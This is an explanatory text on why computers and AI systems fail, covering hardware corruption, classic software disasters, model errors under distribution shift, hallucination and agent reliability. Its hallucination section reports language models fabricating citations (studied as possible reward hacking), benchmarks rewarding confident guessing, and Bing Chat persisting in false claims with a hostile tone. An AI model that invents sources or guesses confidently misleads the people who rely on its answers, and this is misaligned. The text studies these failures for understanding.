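A particle strike is momentary, but a defective or ageing chip can repeat the same mistake many times. If the chip gives no sign of the mistake, engineers call it silent data corruption. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a server that computed the size of some files as zero. The program therefore skipped them, and they went missing from a database. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit and colleagues traced the fault to one core of one processor. The core calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly, but when it calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 and dropped the decimals, it got 0 instead of 156.

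Meta (2025) finds silent corruption in about one device per thousand, compared with one per million for the older problem of bit flips from radiation. Meta does not give the period over which it counted, so these are not strictly failure rates. At one in a thousand, a computing job on 16,000 processors would include about 16 faulty ones.

AI companies train large models on thousands of processors at once. The processors compare the model's output with examples and calculate small corrections, called gradients, to the numbers inside the model. They pool their gradients after each step, so a wrong value from one processor affects the whole model. *Silent data corruption*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, reports that Meta found six such errors in 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), or one every nine days. Google reported one every week or two, though both companies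 could count only the errors they noticed.

Some corruption is easy to notice. A faulty calculation may produce "not a number", the code a computer uses for results such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes this code also results in "not a number", so the error spreads through the cluster and can halt the training. Wrong values that look plausible are worse, and Meta warns that they can make training appear to progress for weeks or months without improving the model.

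In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested which errors do lasting damage. They trained two small language models and, in 1% of the training steps, flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values. Flips in some parts of the model made its measured error jump sharply and then fall back. Flips in the values that determine which words the model relates to each other caused only a small jump at first but left the most damage at the end. Someone watching for sudden jumps would therefore miss some of the worst flips. The models each had fewer than 140 million adjustable numbers, and hardware does not corrupt values on such a regular schedule, so the experiment does not show how much damage such errors do in a large training run.

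The number format also affects the damage. Many models store numbers in a binary version of scientific notation, with some bits for the exponent. Counting the exponent's lowest bit as bit 0, flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by

2^(2^j)

and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides by the same amount. For bit 4 the factor is 65,536. Small gradients have more zeros in their exponents, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them, and enlarged gradients do more harm than shrunken ones. Xia and colleagues therefore scale the gradients up before the vulnerable calculations. They also calculate the most sensitive values twice and compare the results. Together with a third check, this added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time.

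Faulty chips can be hard to find. *SDCs in the Wild*, a study by engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reports that standard diagnostic programs missed more than 60% of defective devices. The 23 defective GPUs they studied made mistakes only with certain data and in certain circuits, and the faults often appeared as the chips aged. To catch such faults, Meta retests its whole fleet of servers every 45 to 60 days and also runs very short tests alongside normal work.

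### Why software fails without wearing out

A ten-year-old program contains the same instructions it had on its first day. It fails when conditions arise that those instructions would always have handled wrongly.

How often software fails depends on the work it does as well as on the program. Suppose a program for the casting robot has a fault that is triggered by one grasp in 100,000. A robot that makes 1,000 grasps a day will fail about once every 100 days, and its owner may mistake this for a random hardware failure. A fleet of 1,000 such robots will fail about ten times a day. If the factory then switches to a casting that triggers the fault on every grasp, all the robots will stop working on the same morning.

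Some faults appear only in rare conditions. In October 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed a fault in some Boeing 737 MAX flight computers that can make an automated navigation function unavailable. According to AVweb's *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*, this happens only during certain procedures after pilots break off a landing (a missed approach). The FAA decided the fault was not a safety concern because the pilots keep full control and get clear warnings. Boeing is preparing a permanent software change.

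Software faults also enter programs in different ways. The casting robot's specification might give a maximum weight of four kilograms when some castings weigh six. A programmer who follows it exactly will still produce a robot that drops the heavier castings. The wrong constant in the earlier encoder example was a coding error. A timing fault arises when the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, for instance if the arm sometimes starts to move before the camera has updated the casting's position. A robot that has worked for years can also fail because its manufacturer sends it a faulty update.

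### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. An inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions explained why in *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The rocket had two identical units for measuring its position and motion, one in use and one as a backup. Both ran software from the older Ariane 4, including a routine that served no purpose after lift-off. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because this had made it easier to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown.

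The routine converted a value related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the value became too large. The programmers had protected four of seven such conversions against overflow but left the other three, including this one, unprotected to limit the processor's workload.

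The backup unit shut down first. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later and sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

It makes sense for a unit to shut itself down after a random hardware failure, because the backup is almost certainly working. It made no sense here, because both units had the same fault. (A later section explains how engineers design backups that do not share faults.) The board blamed errors in specification and design. The conversion worked as it always had, but nobody had designed it for Ariane 5. The requirements for the units had not included the rocket's flight path, and nobody had tested the software on that path.

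### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office reported its investigation in *Patriot Missile Defense: Software Problem Led to System Failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia* (1992).

The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form. The computer stored it in units of 1/8,388,608 (2 to the power of −23). One-tenth is 838,860.8 of these units, but the computer dropped the fraction and stored 838,860. The missing 0.8 of a unit made the calculated time too short by about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted.

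After 100 hours of continuous running, the computer had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second. The accumulated error was therefore

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The radar tracked a missile by searching a small window around its predicted position. The General Accounting Office calculated that after 100 hours the timing error shifted this window by 687 metres, so the system looked in the wrong place. It estimated that the target would fall outside the window after about 20 hours.

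In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the mathematician Robert Skeel explained that the prediction used the difference between two times, so the same error in both would have mostly cancelled out. However, an earlier improvement had put a more accurate conversion into only some parts of the program, which made the remaining error more harmful.

Restarting the computer would have reset the clock, but the designers had expected crews to move the battery often and run it for only a few hours at a time. Israeli forces had reported the drift two weeks before the attack, and the Army had warned users about "very long" run times without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

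### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiotherapy machine that treated patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which had to be between the beam and the patient. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six people, at least three of whom died of their injuries. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the cases in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

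In two accidents at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during that time one part of the program could miss the change. The screen then showed the corrected treatment while the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place. One patient was due to receive 180 rads (a rad is a unit of radiation dose) but received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. The fault occurred only when the operator made the change quickly, which helps to explain why the manufacturer could not reproduce it at first.

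Another overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different fault. During set-up, the program added one to a counter on every pass and checked the position of a part only if the counter was not zero. The counter had eight bits, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the program skipped the check.

The older Therac-20 had a related software fault, but nobody knew about it until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20 also had interlocks, separate circuits that physically prevented the beam from firing in the wrong set-up, so the fault only blew a fuse. The manufacturer left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Years of safe use had shown that the older machine as a whole was safe, but not that its software was correct.

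### Central updates and shared services

A central update can trigger the same fault on millions of computers within minutes. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file of detection rules to computers that ran its software on Windows. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a fault that had been on those computers for months. The program expected 21 values for one kind of rule, but another part of it supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything as the twenty-first value, so the program never read it. A new rule required a specific value, so the program tried to read beyond the end of its list and crashed.

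The program ran in the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too. Many computers loaded the same file when they restarted and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, fewer than 1% of all those running Windows. The affected computers included some at airlines and hospitals. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a few thousand computers first, it would probably have seen the crashes in time to protect the rest. The company later introduced staged releases for such files.

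Machines that work properly can also fail together if they all depend on the same service. In October 2025 an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing, disrupted many websites and apps. In its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025), AWS traced the outage to a timing fault in the system that kept the network addresses of a large database service up to date. Several copies of an automated program installed lists of addresses. One copy ran unusually late and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting outdated lists, then deleted the old list that had just come back into use. This left the service with no addresses, so other programs could not reach it.

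Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but full recovery took most of the day. AWS's system for starting new virtual computers used the same database to keep track of its physical servers. When the database came back, that system had so many servers to check that its requests timed out. Requeuing them added to the backlog. Engineers had to reduce the incoming work and restart parts of the system.

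Updates can have the same effect on vehicles. In the same month, Jeep sent a faulty update to some of its Wrangler 4xe hybrids. *Software update bricks some Jeep 4xe hybrids over the weekend*, from the news site Ars Technica, reports that some lost power while people were driving them. A car that loses power on a motorway puts people in danger, while a crashed office computer can safely stay off. The A320 fleet shows the benefit of keeping an older version of the software available. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, although some older aircraft needed new hardware.

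### What a mathematical proof can establish

Tests alone cannot rule out such faults, because nobody can try every input. A single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. In formal verification, engineers instead prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification allows.

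The Ariane conversion is a simple example. An engineer could write the following specification:

If −32,768 ≤ x ≤ 32,767, then the output equals x, rounded to a whole number.

The condition before the comma is the precondition. The engineer proves that the conversion gives the right output whenever the precondition holds, and must then prove that every part of the program that uses the conversion meets the precondition. The second proof would have needed a limit on the rocket's horizontal speed. It would have succeeded with Ariane 4's limit but failed with Ariane 5's flight path, and the engineers would have found the fault before launch.

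Engineers can look for timing faults with a model checker, a program that explores every order in which a system's operations could occur. Given an accurate description of the AWS system, it should find the order in which one program deletes the list that another has just installed. The number of possible orders grows very quickly, so engineers usually check a simplified version of the system.

Verification has worked on substantial programs. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that the 8,700-line core of an operating system met its specification. The work took about 20 person-years, including building reusable tools. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so it did not rule out failures caused by a flipped bit or a miscalculating chip.

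There is also good evidence that such proofs prevent faults. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) reports more than 325 faults in compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. About six years of processor time spent testing one compiler, CompCert, found no case in which its verified part produced wrong instructions. However, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 faults in three verified systems that each ran across several computers. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions.

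A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. Suppose a robot must stop whenever someone breaks a light beam at the entrance to its work area, and may run whenever the beam is clear. Engineers could prove that the program follows this rule in every case. But if a technician walks through the beam and kneels beside the arm, the beam is clear again, so the robot starts moving and hits the technician. The specification should have required someone to confirm that the area was empty before a restart.

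The engineers can correct that rule once they see the problem, but it is much harder to write a specification for a program that must recognise a casting in a camera image. Nobody has an exact rule for which images show a casting, so there is no complete specification against which to prove the program correct.

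## Why do trained AI models make mistakes?

Nobody can write an exact rule for which images show a casting, so engineers work from examples. They collect thousands of images, mark the casting in each, and use a training program to search for a formula that reproduces the marks. This formula, called the model, contains millions or billions of numbers, which the program adjusts through many rounds of the small corrections (gradients) described earlier.

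A trained model can therefore give a wrong answer even when every line of its code is correct. A programmer could correct the wrong encoder constant because it sat in one place. If a model mistakes a patch of glare for a casting, the computer may have done every multiplication correctly, using numbers that fitted the training examples well. Changing one of those numbers would also affect the answers for many other images, so engineers usually add examples and train the model again, which can make some answers wrong that used to be right.

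### What an average hides

Training reduces the average error. Suppose that inputs x and their correct answers y occur with probabilities given by a distribution D. The expected error of a model f is

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)]

where E is the average over D, and L measures how bad an answer is. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the chance that the next answer will be wrong. Each kind of input counts only as much as it occurs, so the average can be low while the error on a rare kind is high.

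Suppose 99% of castings arrive clean and 1% arrive oily. The vision model is right about 99% of the clean ones and 60% of the oily ones. Its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.9861

or 98.61%, which looks almost as good as the result for clean castings. A test on 1,000 random castings would produce about 14 errors, four of them on the ten or so oily castings. The engineers would miss this pattern unless they had recorded which castings were oily. They might even make it worse. A retrained model that was right about 99.5% of the clean castings but only 30% of the oily ones would have a higher overall accuracy, 98.8%.

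If a new supplier then sends castings and 20% of them are oily, the original model's accuracy drops to 91.2%, even though the model has not changed.

### When conditions change

The change of supplier is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In other shifts, the model receives inputs unlike anything in its training data. A later section covers how accuracy declines over months of use.

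Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one thing at a time: the camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects. One well-known model, π0, succeeded in 94.2% of the original tasks, but in only 15.8% with a different camera view and 6.6% with a different starting pose. Some of the changes were large, such as moving the camera up to twice as far away.

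The finished benchmark has 10,030 variants. Under its standard rules, described in *DIVA* (2026), a model trains only on the original tasks and attempts each variant once. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models Fei and colleagues tested, with two newer models, MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026).

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | MCF-Proto, May 2026 | ΔWAM, October 2026 |
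|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 56.4% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 79.5% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 82.1% | 58.4% |

The newer models cope much better with a changed starting pose, but progress on other kinds of change is uneven. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in six recent models, which averaged 58% under camera changes and 60% under changes to the robot. The best of them, however, averaged 85% over all the changes tested.

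Moving the camera does so much harm because it changes which place on the table each point in the image shows, while a change in lighting does not. An ordinary robot whose camera has moved needs new values for a few stored numbers, but a vision-language-action model may have spread the same information over millions of numbers. The success rate of the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell by less than two percentage points under changes in lighting, background or noise, but was 9.8% with a moved camera.

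Mild changes can have little effect on how often a robot succeeds overall. For each change, *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compares 80 pairs of simulated household runs, one with the change and one without. The robot model GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 59 of the normal runs, 58 with slightly altered lighting and 59 with a slightly turned camera. With altered lighting, however, seven successes became failures and six failures became successes. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because such models usually have a random element.

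Success rates on physical robots can be much lower than in simulation. In *Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 40% of 50 trials on ten real tasks, and GR00T N1.7 in 28%. Two corrections to how the models generate movements raised these rates to 68% and 60%. The tasks differ from LIBERO's, so the gap does not measure how much simulation overstates a model's success rate.

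Training on more varied data can reduce mistakes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot-control model, on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was changed, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose was changed. Such training also covers only the kinds of variation engineers think to include.

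### Shortcut learning

A model can also learn to rely on a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but is not necessarily connected to it, which is called shortcut learning. If every training photograph of a casting shows the same scratched tray, the model may learn to detect the tray instead of the casting.

Zhou and colleagues found robot models that relied on an object's usual position. They told a model to pick up a bottle of salad dressing but took the bottle away. The arm reached for where the bottle normally stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the arm picked up the soup. When the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, the arm still reached for the salad dressing.

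Fei and colleagues tested how much OpenVLA-OFT relies on the words in its instructions. With a blank instruction, the model did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and its success fell sharply only on the group with the longest tasks. When they changed the goal in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. This is probably because LIBERO tests a model on the scenes and instructions it was trained on. If the image alone is enough to predict the right movement, using the words hardly reduces the training error.

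A model that ignores its instructions scores just as well when someone rewords them, so ΔWAM's 91.2% on reworded instructions does not by itself show that the model uses the words. A better test is whether the robot acts differently when the instruction is for a different task.

*RoboInF* (2026), a newer benchmark, scores whether a robot completes its task and whether it also follows the instruction faithfully. In 861 attempts, the model LingBot-VA completed the task 77.9% of the time but met both conditions only 42.2% of the time, so it failed to follow the instruction faithfully in nearly half of the tasks it completed. GR00T N1.7 completed the task 20.5% of the time and met both conditions 6.2% of the time.

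Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores mostly reflect memorised movements. This is consistent with the results for OpenVLA and π0, whose success rates fell to zero in one group of tasks when the objects were in new positions. But π0.5, which had more varied training, still succeeded 38% of the time, so models seem to rely on memorised positions to different degrees.

### Rare combinations

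A model may handle oily castings and glare separately but fail on an oily casting in glare. Such combinations are much more common than they seem. Suppose 20 unusual conditions each occur independently in 2% of cases. Any particular pair occurs together in one case in 2,500, so a training set of 10,000 images would contain about four examples. Yet about 6% of cases have at least two unusual conditions.

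Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair. They asked whether two changes together did more harm than their separate effects predict. If s₀ is the success rate with no change, and s₁ and s₂ are the rates with one change each, their measure of interaction is zero when the rate with both changes is

s₁ × s₂ / s₀

If a moved camera lowers success from 97% to 60%, and image noise lowers it from 97% to 77%, the formula predicts 48% for both together. In the experiment, the model consistently did worse under paired conditions than the formula predicted. Testing each condition separately would therefore have made the model look more robust than it was.

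### Ambiguous input

Some mistakes happen because the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. A single camera image, for instance, may not show whether an object is small and near or large and far away. If the same image comes from a small, near object 60% of the time and a large, distant one 40% of the time, a model that sees only that image can't be right more than 60% of the time.

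*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to put headphones on a stand, a task that requires precise alignment, with cameras in positions not included in training. A model trained on several views succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts. A method that encourages the same movement from different views raised this to 14. The paper attributes the remaining failures partly to thin objects and uncertain depth. With the same method, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, which is larger and guides the movement through contact.

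More training on the same kind of image cannot supply information those images lack, but another sensor may. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a second camera on the robot's wrist succeeded in 56.4% of the tasks with a changed main camera, compared with 10.4% for a version without the wrist camera.

Text can be ambiguous too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of an old type of language model that predicted each word from only the two before it. The model has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" with "his mind", but in both cases it predicts the next word from "out of" alone. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

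### Why language models make things up

Modern language models process far more context, yet they still produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia wrote for the government that cited nonexistent works and included an invented court quotation. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) stresses that hallucinations occur with ordinary questions, even without an attack.

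Kalai and colleagues argue that both the training and the scoring of language models reward guessing. A revised version of their argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn. Birthdays follow none, so the model can only know a birthday if the text contains it, preferably many times. The proof uses the fact that a model which gives every sentence a probability can also serve as a judge of sentences, by accepting those above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that, approximately,

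rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged sentences

when half of the judged sentences are true and half false. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will also write false ones.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the argument leads to a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. The full formula subtracts some corrections, which lower the minimum to about 18% with 100 million training examples and 364 possible wrong dates for each person. It also subtracts an allowance for any mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies.

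After pretraining, developers train the model further to give useful answers and compare versions on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know" and the tenth gave little.

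Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, illustrate the effect. The model o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time. GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time and wrong only 20.8% of the time, because it declined to answer most questions. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. When both models were told that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too and came out slightly ahead.

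### How well the argument holds up

The mathematical proofs rely on simplifying assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala, in an earlier proof, defined a fact as anything that can appear in the source documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacked. The 2025 proof avoids this problem by starting from a set of false statements, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains errors, which should lead models to make more mistakes.

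Invented references are harder to explain with the argument about one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues concede that publications usually appear in many places, so few should be one-off facts, yet models often invent references. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used 900 questions about law, science and medicine to compare the same openly available models before and after further training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after the training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but not in the original ones.

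That fits the idea that training rewards answers which look well supported. But Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they did not have. Naboulsi did not change the reward during training, which would be necessary to settle the matter. There is a strong case that common scoring rules favour guessing, but how much of today's hallucination they cause remains uncertain.

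Hallucinations are still common on difficult questions. The website Live in the Future reports results from a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience for models from spring 2026. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. If this rate is the share of the remaining questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to about 37% of the whole test. These figures are second-hand, and the test is deliberately hard, so they don't measure how often users get false answers.

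### Calibration

A model can do less damage if it is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, about 800 of them are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a forecaster who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but can't predict any toss.

Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names several possible causes of overconfidence, including training that rewards confident answers whether or not they are right.

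In a test on SimpleQA in February 2026, Kalai and colleagues told four models how they would score the answers. A correct answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost L points. (They worded this as an equivalent reward for not answering.) A model with probability p of being right should answer only if

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 75% with a penalty of three points and 90% with a penalty of nine. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. All four had negative scores at both penalties, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of three means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong.

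### Declining to answer

Declining to answer, or abstention, raises accuracy but lowers coverage, which is the share of cases in which the system gives an answer. The researchers tested a simple method on the same four models without giving them the scoring rule. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they agreed and declined otherwise. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

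| Model | Coverage, before → after | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 70% | 71% → 61% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 93% → 56% | 49% → 42% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 96% → 51% | 49% → 36% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% → 54% | 37% → 34% | 55% → 63% |

The four models' answers became more trustworthy, but each model gave fewer correct answers in total, so all four would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for errors in each question, though they acknowledge that real users rarely do this.

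OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that no model can reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. This is true in principle, since a program that answers only the questions in a checked database and declines all others will never make anything up. But for a general-purpose model, declining is useful only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

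Letting a vision model refer some castings to a person raises its accuracy only if it refers the ones it is more likely to get wrong. If it refers every oily casting, it still handles 99% of castings and is right about 99% of those. If it refers a random 1% instead, its accuracy stays at 98.61%. Comparing two of the model's answers helps only when its errors vary from one attempt to the next. A model that has learned to detect the tray instead of the casting will report a casting in an empty tray both times, so comparing the answers won't reveal the error.

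## Why do AI agents fail on long tasks?

If a vision model misjudges a casting's position, one grasp fails. An AI agent's mistake can affect more steps, because the agent often uses the result of one action as the starting point for the next. Suppose an agent prepares a company's monthly accounts. It opens 40 invoices, copies the amounts into a table, converts those in foreign currencies and emails a summary to the owner. If it copies one amount from the wrong line, the total, the tax and the email will be wrong too.

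### How errors accumulate

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is

p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. The chances of success multiply across steps, which is also why the robot with 30 good actuators was unreliable. At 98% per step, the agent finishes 100 steps correctly 13% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes them correctly 90% of the time.

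This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. In practice, an error message or a total that doesn't match the bank statement may alert it to a mistake, and it can go back and fix it. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an error behind, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Making a tenth as many mistakes in the first place would have the same effect.

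An undetected early mistake can make later errors more likely, because later steps may depend on it. Suppose an agent records the wrong currency for a supplier at step 10 of a 100-step task, and this raises the chance of an error in each later step from 1% to 5%. The remaining 90 steps will then contain 4.5 errors on average instead of 0.9. The agent also has more work to redo the later the mistake is found. If it is found at step 12, the agent has to redo two steps. If it is found at step 95, the agent has to redo 85, and it can't take back any emails it has already sent.

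*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes long conversations in 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing Chat stuck to false claims after users had corrected them, and its tone sometimes became hostile. A chatbot's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one, so one bad reply can lead to more. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

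### Time horizons

The research organisation METR measures how an agent's success falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then ran AI agents on the same tasks. They calculated each agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The best agent at the time, which used the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives each agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

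A horizon of one hour refers to the amount of work a person does in an hour, which an agent might finish in minutes. METR (2026) stresses in a note on the measure's limitations that it does not mean the agent can work alone for an hour. METR's tasks also leave out some difficulties of ordinary work. A computer could score every task, and none required the agent to deal with other agents.

### Ord's constant failure rate

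Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for METR's results. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes again measured in human working time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the exponential formula for a constant failure rate, with h as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord pointed out that a long chain of subtasks would produce this pattern if failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. He took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

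The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h

so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. Its 99% horizon should be only 52 seconds. Ord calculated that, if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. By METR's account, horizons then grew about sixfold in nine months. At that pace the delay would be less than two years.

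METR's estimates of the 80% horizon are somewhat lower than those from Ord's formula. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon, while the formula predicts 19 minutes. Ord considered the two figures close enough, given how noisy the data were. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

### Why the choice of curve matters

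METR does not measure the two horizons separately. It fits a single curve to all of an agent's results and reads both from it. The curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon on this curve is always 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon, which is 0.25 when β equals 1. Comparing METR's pair with Ord's 0.32 is therefore partly a comparison of two formulas.

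The curve can also be based on little data. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that only 14 of METR's task samples took people between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and the fitted curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted. METR's note on its modelling assumptions (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. But METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and the new values were mostly within the earlier margins of error, so the estimates do not depend entirely on the choice of tasks.

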